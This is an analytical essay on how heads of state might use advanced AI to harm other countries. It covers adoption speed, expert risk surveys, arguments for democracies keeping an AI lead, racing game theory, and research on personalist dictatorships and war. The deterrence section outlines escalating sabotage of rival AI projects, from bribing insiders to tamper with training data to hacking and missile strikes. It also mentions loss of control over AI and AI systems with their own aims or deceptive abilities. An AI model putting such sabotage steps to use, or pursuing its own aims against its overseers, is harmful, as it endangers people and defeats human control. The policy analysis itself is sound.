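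The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a ministry around one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need three to five more years to reach wide use. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected but were still being adopted slowly in production. People who expect faster change reply that past delays may be a poor guide, because very capable AI could solve many of the problems that slow its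 adoption.

Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss impatient heads of state, but their position has some implications for them. A president who buys access to a frontier model in January will probably not have an AI-run ministry by March, because officials first have to connect the model to old databases, rewrite procedures and train staff. Slow adoption would therefore prolong the protection provided by officials' power to refuse. An impatient leader might skip the tests, which would make accidents more likely. Or the leader might turn to uses that need few people, such as hacking or propaganda abroad, in which case slow adoption would change the kind of harm as well as delay it.

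The essay also calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on making AI systems behave well or on keeping them out of the wrong hands. A country with a dangerous neighbour can build resilience without predicting who will govern next door. If engineers can restore the power grid within hours, an attack on it does less harm, and a leader has less to gain from trying. In the inequality, this would lower both F, the harm abroad, and p, the leader's estimate of the chance of success.

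The weakness of the argument about slow organisations is that a leader may be able to force the pace in armies and security services, the institutions that can do the most harm abroad. In Lawfare, Sullivan argues that military AI spreads differently from AI in private companies. Strategic competition rewards armies that adopt it early, other people are often the ones harmed by their experiments, and secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the results. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat military AI as an exception with "unique dynamics".

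A leader's order may not be enough to get armed forces to use AI well. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, told Rodriguez, a podcast host, that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition", which would depend on whose organisational culture could make good use of the technology. AI accounted for only about 1% of the American defence budget. A president can order the purchase of drones, but that does not ensure that officers understand them. Scharre expected the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, which has fewer of the logistical problems that slow physical war. It would help to know how long armies and civilian agencies each take to get from a leader's order to routine use, and how much that time varies with the leader.

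### How experts rank the dangers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

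They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations would continue their existing practices, and once on the assumption that they would also take cost-effective measures against AI risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under existing practices, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | Chance of catastrophe, with measures |
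|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI with abilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems. "False information" refers to falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, and deliberate disinformation was a separate risk. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, the two most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks, named by 26.8%, and power centralisation,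 named by 23.5%.

The ranking does little to settle whether leaders or structures matter more. Misuse, racing and concentrated power have almost identical severity scores, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The categories also combine different kinds of actors. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with ordinary AI tools, while "power centralisation" includes companies as well as governments. When the experts explained why power centralisation would be hard to prevent, many of their reasons were structural, such as economies of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other.

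The percentages may be too high. Specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who agree to take a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the participants were from Europe or North America, so the results are weak evidence of how experts elsewhere see the danger.

The second set of answers bears more directly on whether competition leaves leaders any choice. The experts thought that cost-effective measures would cut the chance of racing causing a catastrophe from about 17% to 7%. If they are right, governments and companies could avoid more than half of this danger by acting differently, so they have some control over the race. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The researchers also point out that domestic laws may not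 be enough against dangers that cross borders, such as racing. A leader who slows down alone may only let a rival get ahead.

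## The view that democracies must stay ahead, and the objection from countries without advanced AI

Who governs a rival partly determines how much it matters if that rival gets ahead. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that the greatest danger of this kind is an autocrat with the strongest AI, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the policies he recommends would also hold back some of its competitors.

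### Why autocrats come first

Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of perhaps 50 million AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner and about ten times as fast as a person. As in the argument about AI-enabled coups, a dictator who owned them would not need human enforcers. The dictator could also use them against other countries, and Amodei thinks a country without comparable AI would fare like mice in a war against humans. He therefore worries about a worldwide dictatorship.

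It might not take a war to get there. Besides drone swarms, Amodei lists surveillance that could find disloyal people in billions of conversations, propaganda from AI agents that have known their users for years, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression:

| Actor, in order of concern | Main reason for concern | What limits the danger |
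|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States in AI, autocratic, and already running a high-tech surveillance state | Too few advanced chips |
| Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around its legal safeguards | Those safeguards, though some are eroding |
| Other non-democracies with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and run frontier models on them | They do not develop frontier models |
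| AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and influence over many users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would still deter an invader, because very capable AI might locate nuclear submarines, disable the satellites that warn of a launch, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. A government might also hesitate to answer a drone swarm with a nuclear strike. He expects other defences to work only for countries with comparable AI, and there may be few of those if the leading country keeps pulling ahead.

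His main remedy is to stop selling chips, chip-making equipment and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He would also supply AI to the armies and intelligence services of democracies, partly so that they can "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Officials in Beijing may well see that as a threat, which would give them another reason to race to build advanced AI.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the ranking. Amodei accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The post replies that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country, and that foreigners should ask whether a government is aggressive beyond its borders. This is a good objection to any argument that infers conquest abroad directly from repression at home. A weaker form of Amodei's argument still holds,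 because a ruler whom nobody at home can stop is more dangerous if he does turn aggressive. Judging how often autocrats do so requires historical evidence.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, or point to its $200 million Pentagon contract, as The Decoder reported. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

### Spending a lead on caution

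Amodei thinks staying ahead could let democracies take more care over safety, rather than forcing them to cut corners. If they deny autocracies chips for a few years, they gain a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts the desirable lead at 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would be reluctant to regulate them.

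An 18-month lead would let a government use six months for testing, but the government would still have to choose to do so, and its lead would shrink to a year unless its rival also slowed down. The best outcome that Anthropic describes is a lead that keeps growing, which leaves less room for delay.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They compare two ways of seeing the choice between two countries. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one of the countries:

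| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

With the numbers in the middle column, racing is better whatever the other country does. The right-hand column also accounts for the risks of racing, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war, and the benefits of cooperation. With those numbers, if the other country holds back with probability x, holding back is worth 5x on average and racing is worth 3x + (1 − x), so holding back is better when x is above one third. This threshold is just an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes.

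Much of the disagreement is about whether countries could enforce international limits on AI. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI and does not see how anyone could enforce a halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that Cold War rivals managed to cooperate, and that inspections and severe sanctions could make cheating less attractive. They admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Even a small, successful trial of inspections between the United States and China would be better evidence than either side now has.

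### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want the West to stay competitive in AI, but they think rivals would never let one country get far ahead. Suppose the United States starts building a superintelligence. China is in danger if the United States loses control of the system, and also if it keeps control, because it could then dominate China. Either way, China has a reason to disable the project, and the United States has the same reason to disable a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

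A government could begin with espionage and then move to covert sabotage, for example by bribing or blackmailing an insider to tamper with training data. If that failed, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling system, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defending against these attacks is much harder than carrying them out. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still sabotage it.

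The proposal has the advantage of not relying on anyone's good character, and it applies to an elected president as much as to a dictator. In the earlier inequality, it lowers p, the leader's estimate of the chance of success. But Hendrycks and colleagues say it works only if the most destabilising AI stays with rational actors, so it offers little protection against a reckless leader. It also covers only bids for dominance. A president who sends existing drones against a small neighbour would not trigger it, and the neighbour probably could not sabotage anything.

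Governments have to know what their rivals are building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that they could miss an important advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly. Suppose, in an invented example, that a government watches 50 large foreign projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If it recognises a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly raises the alarm over 5% of ordinary projects, it should expect 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones. The same problem arises whenever real bids are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Inspections would help, but governments preparing to sabotage each other would first have to agree to them.

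*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a credible threat of sabotage requires clear red lines that others can monitor, as well as the ability and will to carry it out. It questions whether world leaders would go as far as destroying data centres, since most past sabotage took place in wartime. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival states to see inside and do damage. A leader who thinks the other side is bluffing may ignore the threat.

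Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at the leading AI projects to improve, partly because AI can find and fix software flaws. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a government would have only missiles left to stop a rival's project. It might fire them at the wrong data centre because the rival had hidden the real project elsewhere, and that could lead to nuclear war. Deterrence might also be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge, visible data centres.

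Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say which danger is greater. Deterrence might at least buy time for cooperation, unless the hostility it caused made cooperation impossible. Some analysts connected with the research organisation RAND prefer to lower the stakes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, because a leader whose country could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first.

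### When the danger is a democracy's own leader

A democracy's lead in AI passes to whoever wins the next election. A cautious president might build a lead that a reckless successor uses against other countries, so voters who support staying ahead are also trusting leaders they have not yet chosen. This concern is hard to dismiss because Torges forecasts that most of the risk of extreme power concentration involves a head of government.

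Amodei would arm democracies only "within limits", using AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He accepts that autonomous weapons and AI strategists have legitimate uses, but wants strict scrutiny of both because he fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button".

Supporters of the policy can reply that a democratic leader still faces more obstacles than a dictator. Courts can block orders, legislatures can refuse money, and voters can remove the leader before a temporary advantage becomes permanent. These checks can make misuse less likely even if they sometimes fail, but they have to work quickly. A court ruling that takes a year is little use against a drone attack carried out overnight. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that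 judges or a legal panel could have access to an "off switch" for autonomous weapons.

Several democracies could also share control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on how the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, argues that if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. If each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of turning authoritarian, and any use of the system needs three votes, the risk that authoritarian governments hold a majority is just under 1%. If the same crisis would turn all five authoritarian together, the risk is 10%. The voting rule would also offer little protection if all the data centres were in one country whose president could send soldiers to seize them.

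A democracy's checks, like most safeguards against coups, mainly protect its own citizens, which weakens this reply. In his later essay, Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use but keep them for defence against foreign adversaries, and a president can describe many attacks as defence. In his January essay, he goes further in one respect, suggesting that some offensive uses of such weapons should count as crimes against humanity. Until other countries can enforce such a rule, foreigners will depend largely on how much the leading country's voters and judges care about them.

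### Countries that would bear the harm without a say

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of these countries' case. It concerned future AI that could match or outperform people at economically valuable work. Abungu and colleagues use "Global South" to mean more than 130 countries, excluding China. Although rich countries are building the technology, they expected it to do disproportionate harm where institutions are weak and wars are common.

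Many of these countries have no data protection law or struggle to enforce the one they have. Courts may be corrupt, and governments sometimes co-opt the civil society groups that should hold them to account. Armed conflict is also frequent. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. AI-enabled weapons could make these conflicts deadlier by letting poorly trained fighters do things that once took great skill.

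Poor countries that cannot build these weapons can still be attacked with them. Abungu and colleagues point out that foreign powers often arm local factions. In Sudan's war, for example, the alleged foreign suppliers of arms and drones include Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, China reportedly supplied the government with weapons and drones, while Rwanda sent troops to support the M23 rebels. A leader who arms a faction abroad already risks few of his own soldiers, and could risk even fewer if AI weapons needed fewer trainers and operators.

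This argument rests on existing weaknesses and past wars, not on measured harm from AI, and it fits some of the 130 countries much better than others. But it does not depend on which great power is ahead. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes both American and Chinese companies as threats to African control over AI, and compares their expansion to a "digital land grab". Anthropic, by contrast, wants Washington to promote exports of American AI so that Chinese companies do not gain influence in these markets, but an African government may see little difference between depending on American companies and depending on Chinese ones.

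Forethought's note is an example of how easily an argument can overlook countries without advanced AI. Forethought argues that sharing power among all countries, instead of a coalition of democracies, would add relatively little. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This may be a fair way to think about the diversity of moral views in government, but it is a poor way to think about who gets hurt, because the last step includes most of the people alive. Forethought does say that outsiders should receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly because frightened governments might otherwise steal the AI or attack the project.

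### What these countries ask for, and whether it would arm more leaders

Abungu and colleagues do not think that poor countries can solve the problem with domestic laws alone, because people can get around internet blocks and the relevant data centres may be abroad. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, prepare policies for it and form coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western states while the technology is still in development. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose:

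- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

One worry is that wider access to AI would also put it in the hands of more leaders who might misuse it. Researchers who make the case for the Global South give grounds for this worry. Segun and colleagues note that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and Abungu and colleagues expect the spread of AI weapons to increase the number of attackers.

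But these proposals are mainly about influence and protection. A safety institute could test a surveillance system before the police bought it, and a seat in negotiations does not give a president new weapons. Even access to AI comes in different forms. A clinic can use a model that runs on a company's servers, and the company can cut off a customer who tries to plan an attack with it. The company can't do this once a government has its own copy of the model. With remote access, however, the company's home government could threaten disconnection to pressure the clinic's country. Cyber defence is a harder case, because a model that finds flaws for a government to repair can also find flaws in its neighbour's systems.

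Restricting a country's access to frontier models would also not stop weapons supplied from abroad. If foreign sponsors are the main source, such restrictions will do little to protect the country's people, and limits on arms transfers will matter more. The case for restricting access is stronger if local governments and armed groups mostly adapt commercial systems themselves. Investigators could show which is more common by tracing captured drones and their software back to the suppliers.

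## Whether the person in office changes the risk of war

Comparing a country's wars under successive leaders reveals little about what each leader caused, because other things usually change at the same time. Voters may elect a hawkish president after a neighbour begins to arm, and the neighbour may do more than the president to cause the war that follows. The earlier comparison of Stalin with Khrushchev and Gorbachev has the same weakness. To separate the effects of leaders from those of their circumstances, researchers need cases in which chance decides who stays in office.

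### Assassinations that succeeded and failed

In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) found such cases in attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They collected 298 attempts, of which 59 killed the leader. They compare the successful attempts with failed ones in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. In these attempts, a leader's survival can depend on the path of a bullet or a small change of schedule. They write that Hitler would probably have died in 1939 if he had stayed 13 minutes longer in a Munich beer hall.

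The failed attempts serve as a control group. Both groups may contain more than their share of unstable countries and hated rulers, because in both somebody seriously tried to kill the leader. If luck decided which leaders died, any later difference between the groups should come from the deaths. Jones and Olken checked this assumption and found that guns killed more often than bombs, but that otherwise neither the details of the attack nor the country's situation did much to predict whether the leader survived.

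The death of an autocrat made a large difference at home. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that a country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow regular procedures, and these differences were still visible a decade or more later. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. One would expect this difference if democratic institutions work much the same way whoever is in charge, while an autocracy depends heavily on one person.

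The results on war are less clear. Small conflicts already under way intensified after a leader's death, and large ones may have ended sooner. The method measures only the difference in outcomes between successful and failed assassination attempts, so failed attempts could account for part of any effect. For example, an autocrat who survives a bomb may arrest the opposition. A further analysis suggested that successful attempts account for most of the difference, though there were signs that failed ones slightly reduced the chance of democracy.

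None of this shows how often a different leader would have started a war. Wars are rare, and 59 deaths are too few to detect a change in how often they begin. If a country has a 3% chance of starting a war in any given year, about two wars would be expected in the year after the 59 deaths. If losing a leader doubled the risk, the expected number would be about four, but four or more would occur about one time in ten even if the risk had not changed. An assassination can also set off a struggle over the succession or a hunt for foreign culprits, so its effects are not only those of changing the leader. And the study averages over all the leaders who died, without identifying which kinds of leader are dangerous to other countries.

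### Four types of dictatorship

Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, looked for the kinds of dictator who start conflicts. Her starting point is that many dictators have a domestic audience of regime insiders, such as senior party officials or generals. Weeks sorts dictatorships by whether such an audience exists and by whether civilians or officers are in charge:

| | Civilians in charge | Officers in charge |
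|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish the leader | Machine | Junta |
| Nobody can punish the leader | Boss | Strongman |

Suppose a dictator wants to seize a disputed island. In a machine, party officials can remove a leader who loses a war, and most of them don't especially favor force, so the leader has good reason to hesitate. In a junta, the generals can also remove the leader, but they are less likely to object to the plan because their training has taught them to treat force as a routine option and to be wary of diplomacy. In a personalist regime, which a boss or strongman runs, no insiders can reliably stop the invasion or punish the leader if it fails.

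Weeks's second reason to worry about personalist regimes is that the people who win this much personal power are often unusually ambitious and violent. Many rose through a revolution, a civil war or a coup, which may have taught them that force works. Because this is true of civilians as well as officers, Weeks expected bosses to be almost as belligerent as strongmen, followed by juntas and then machines.

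In the inequality from the first section, a domestic audience raises s, the share of the cost that the leader personally bears. The selection of violent leaders affects other terms, because these leaders may value conquest more, overrate their chances or care less about foreigners. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in historical data because personalist regimes usually have both a violent leader and a weak domestic audience.

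### How Weeks tested the idea

Weeks used data on roughly the second half of the twentieth century. Each observation is an ordered pair of states in one year, so Argentina acting against Britain in 1982 is one observation and Britain acting against Argentina that year is another. The outcome is whether the first state in the pair started a militarised dispute, meaning it was the first to threaten or use force. Most such disputes fall far short of war.

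She then used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. In simplified form, the model is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × regime type + b₂ × other factors

P is the probability that the first state starts a dispute with the second. The other factors include military power, alliances, trade and distance. The model includes them so that, for instance, a boss does not look aggressive merely because he governs a powerful country with many neighbours. If b₁ for bosses were 0.69, the odds of a dispute would be about twice as high under a boss as under the type of regime used for comparison, with the other factors equal. A stricter version of the test compares each pair of states only with the same pair in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as geography.

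Weeks found that personalist regimes started more conflicts than other types, and that strongmen, the personalist regimes led by military officers, were the most belligerent. "Machines", her term for civilian regimes whose elites can constrain the leader, were no more belligerent overall than democracies. This matters for the argument that democracies must stay ahead in AI because autocracies are dangerous to their neighbours. If Weeks is right, whether anybody can stop a government's leader should concern outsiders more than whether the government holds free elections.

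A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) roundtable on Weeks's later book concluded that the United States and China should be unlikely to fight each other, that a nuclear Iran might be less of a threat if it is a machine, and that Russia's elite could reduce Russian aggression by constraining its president, even without full democracy. These judgements depend on the type of regime, which can change while the same party or person stays in power. If a machine's leader gradually removes every rival, it becomes a boss's regime, and any reassurance based on the old label is out of date.

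### Revolutions and the ability to build a bomb

If unconstrained leaders affect the risk of war, countries that go through similar upheavals should behave differently depending on who ends up in charge. Countries that have recently had a revolution are more likely than others to get into military conflicts. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Colgan and Weeks (2014) found that revolutions were significantly more likely to lead to conflict abroad when they produced a personalist dictatorship than when they produced another form of government. They argue that revolutions tend to bring aggressive, risk-tolerant people to power, and that a personalist regime then frees them to act.

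Comparing the two kinds of revolution is more informative than comparing revolutionary countries with peaceful ones, but how a revolution ends is not random. A hostile neighbour might make war more likely and also help a revolutionary leader justify taking sole command, which could explain some of the difference between the two kinds.

Other studies examine what happens when a leader gains a new capability. A state has nuclear latency if it has no nuclear weapon but has the technology to build one fairly quickly. Its leader may feel safer using force, because opponents have to consider that an attack could push the state to build a bomb. *When personalism matters* (2024) combines data on this technology with Weeks's data on regimes for the years 1945 to 2000. It counts a state as latent if the state runs at least a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

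For a typical ordered pair of states, latency raised the estimated chance that the first would start a dispute with the second in a given year from about 0.015% to 0.021%, an increase of 40%. If a state faced 150 others and each pair carried this average risk, its chance of starting at least one dispute in a year would rise from about 2.2% to 3.1%. The risk is much higher between neighbours. Personalist regimes were also more likely to pursue the technology, with an estimated chance of 9.9%, compared with 5.3% for other regimes.

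*When personalism matters* mainly examined whether latency emboldens some regimes more than others. It measured personalism with an index from 0 to 1, based on yes-or-no questions about how free the leader is from constraints. The higher the score, the more latency increased the chance of starting a dispute. The increase was statistically significant only above a score of about 0.66, and only by a lenient standard that accepts a 10% chance of a false positive. Most regimes score close to 0 or 1, so the data contain little information about partly constrained leaders.

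The leader's attitude to force may matter less than the institutions around the leader. In earlier research on nuclear latency (the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons), hawkish leaders started more disputes than dovish ones in states without latency, but not in states with it. That is a reason to measure constraints as well as personality. However, the technology may not have changed these leaders' behaviour, because a leader who already expects a confrontation has a reason to acquire it first. Iraq, for example, had nuclear latency before it invaded Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein might have invaded without it.

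Actual nuclear weapons may also affect different states differently. Asghar (2025), in *Nuclear weapons and interstate conflict behavior*, found that they embolden states to start conflicts, but that whether this makes a state more belligerent depends on how much control civilians have relative to the military. These recent studies support the general idea that domestic institutions affect what leaders do with a powerful technology, but they extend Weeks's argument more than they replicate it. The latency study reuses her regime data and stops in 2000, so it can't show whether her result holds for later leaders or under a new classification of regimes.

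### Hostile borders

One criticism is that dangerous surroundings might produce both military rule and war. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, argues that a country with a disputed border builds a large army, which then has the resources and unity to take over the government. The same border also gives the country something to fight about. Officers in power would then look aggressive even if civilians in their place would have done the same.

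An invented example shows how this could mislead researchers. Suppose that countries with a disputed border start a conflict in 10% of years and other countries do so in 2%, whatever type of regime governs them. If juntas face a disputed border 80% of the time and machines only 20%, juntas will start conflicts in 8.4% of years and machines in 3.6%. Juntas will look more than twice as belligerent, even though the type of regime has no effect.

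Kim found that rule by the military as an institution was more likely to emerge and survive in countries with territorial rivals next door, which was not true of other kinds of dictatorship. Once Kim took these rivalries into account, military regimes were no more likely than civilian dictatorships to start conflicts. This held for militarised disputes in general, for those in which a state used force and for a separate list of international crises. Without that adjustment, military regimes looked more aggressive, but only in disputes about territory.

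Kim's study weakens the evidence that military rulers raise the risk of war, but not most of the evidence that unconstrained civilian rulers do. Civilian personalist regimes were consistently the most belligerent type, and monarchies were the most peaceful. Hostile borders alone do not seem to explain why these civilian regimes start so many conflicts, but some other common cause could be responsible. Oil money, for instance, might free a ruler from needing allies at home and also pay for an army.

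Kim describes research by Debs and Goemans that casts doubt on the claim that personalist leaders worry less about defeat. They found that losing a war endangers dictators' hold on office more than democratic leaders', and that the danger does not differ significantly between kinds of dictator. Debs and Goemans also argue that fear of losing office can cause wars. A ruler who expects prison or death after losing power may refuse to give up a disputed province because the concession could bring down the regime. If this is right, making a leader personally safer could sometimes make peace easier.

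### Disagreement about the labels

Researchers also disagree about which regimes belong to which type. Siverson and Johnson (2016), in *Trigger-happy?*, compared Weeks's classification with an earlier one by Lai and Slater that uses the same four category names. In the years that both cover, Weeks counts 105 leaders as heading juntas and Lai and Slater count 50, but only 16 leaders are on both lists. The lists match better if juntas and strongmen are merged into a single military category. One list then has 165 leaders, the other has 185, and 121 are on both. Even so, nearly half of the leaders classed as military appear on only one list.

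Some of the disagreement is understandable. A general may take power with fellow officers, push them aside over several years and end up ruling alone, and researchers may disagree about when his sole rule began. They might also judge a leader to be unconstrained partly because he started a reckless war, which is a problem for the theory because the supposed cause would then already include the effect. A good classification would rely only on information from before the conflict, such as who controlled promotions in the army.

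Siverson and Johnson used the disagreement to test whether the results depend on the labels, repeating their analysis with three classifications. They measured how long leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999 waited before starting their first dispute. General Galtieri of Argentina, for example, became head of the junta in December 1981, and the invasion of the Falkland Islands began less than four months later. The researchers' model estimates the chance, at each moment, that a leader who has not yet started a dispute will do so, and it includes leaders who left office without ever starting one.

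Military leaders started disputes sooner under all three classifications, except for juntas in Lai and Slater's, and strongmen were the fastest. No type of civilian dictator, including bosses, was significantly quick to start a dispute. A military background therefore seems to matter for speed, whereas Kim's results suggest that civilian personalist rulers start the most conflicts. Both could be true if bosses wait until they have secured their position at home. Territorial rivalry may also explain part of the officers' haste, since a general who takes over a country with a disputed border inherits the dispute on taking power.

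The evidence makes it likely that who governs affects the risk of conflict, and that the effect is larger where nobody can punish the leader. It is stronger for threats and limited uses of force than for major wars, which are too rare for this kind of analysis. It also doesn't establish how much of the danger comes from the absence of anyone who can punish the leader, and how much from the sort of person who rises to power under those conditions.

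### If AI weakens domestic audiences

Applying these findings to AI is an inference, because none of the studies includes a government that had replaced its soldiers or officials with AI. If AI replaced the people a ruler depends on, as Forethought fears, the party officials in a machine or the generals in a junta would have much less to threaten the leader with. Under Weeks's theory, such a regime should then behave more like a boss's or a strongman's.

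How quickly this would happen depends on why personalist regimes are belligerent. If the main cause is the missing audience, the risk should rise as soon as the insiders lose their power, even if the leader stays the same. If the main cause is that violent people tend to win power in these regimes, a cautious party secretary who acquires an automated army may remain cautious, and the risk would rise under a successor who had fought for the job. A third possibility, based on Debs and Goemans's argument, is that a leader with loyal machines would be less afraid of being overthrown and therefore more willing to compromise.

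AI might also make personalist rulers more dangerous. As Kim explains, a ruler who fears a coup often promotes officers for their loyalty and sets military units against each other. Both practices make a coup harder but the army worse at fighting. A ruler with obedient AI systems might not have to choose between a loyal army and an effective one. Past personalist regimes would then be a poor guide to this danger, because some of their ambitions failed for lack of competent forces.

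To test the inference, researchers would need a yearly record of how much military, police and administrative work AI does in each state, and a separate measure of whether insiders can still remove the leader. They could then compare each state before and after automation and check whether it started more disputes than similar states that automated later. The analysis would have to account for territorial rivalries and use several independent regime classifications. It should also count cyberattacks and drone strikes, which older dispute data may miss.

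They would also need to know how willing each leader was to use force before taking office. *Checks and Balances*, a course text that re-examines Weeks's hypotheses, describes such a test. If Weeks is right, machines should be as good as democracies at keeping a leader's willingness to use force from leading to conflict, and juntas, bosses and strongmen should be worse at it. Adding AI data to the test could show whether automation makes a machine worse at this while the same leader is in office.

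Conflicts are so rare that a clear answer could take decades. The fate of leaders after failed military operations would be an earlier sign. If leaders who had automated their armies and ministries stayed in office after such failures much more often than other leaders did, domestic audiences would probably be losing their power over them, even if wars had not yet become more frequent.

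## How leaders' decisions have harmed other countries in the past

Studies of which leaders start conflicts usually record who first threatened or used force. Much of the harm comes later, and some of it reaches countries that had no part in the conflict. Five well-known cases, none of which depended on advanced AI, show different ways this has happened. They also differ in how strongly the evidence ties the decision to the leader and in how many people had to cooperate.

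### Charles Taylor arms rebels in Sierra Leone

In March 1991 a rebel group called the Revolutionary United Front attacked Sierra Leone from Liberia. Charles Taylor, who then led a rebel army in Liberia and became the country's president in August 1997, supported the invasion. The rebels killed tens of thousands of people in the eleven-year war that followed, according to PRI (2012).

After a trial with 115 witnesses and 1,522 exhibits, the Special Court for Sierra Leone found that Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, had supplied rebels in Sierra Leone with arms from 1997 to 2001, often in exchange for diamonds (*Judgement Summary*, 2012). In late 1998 he helped their commander, Sam Bockarie, obtain a larger arms shipment than any before it from Burkina Faso, and he provided the trucks that took it across the border. The two men also planned an attack on the diamond district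 of Kono, with the capital, Freetown, as the final target. Taylor told Bockarie to make the operation "fearful". In January 1999 rebel troops, mostly from an allied faction, entered Freetown, where they murdered, raped and mutilated civilians.

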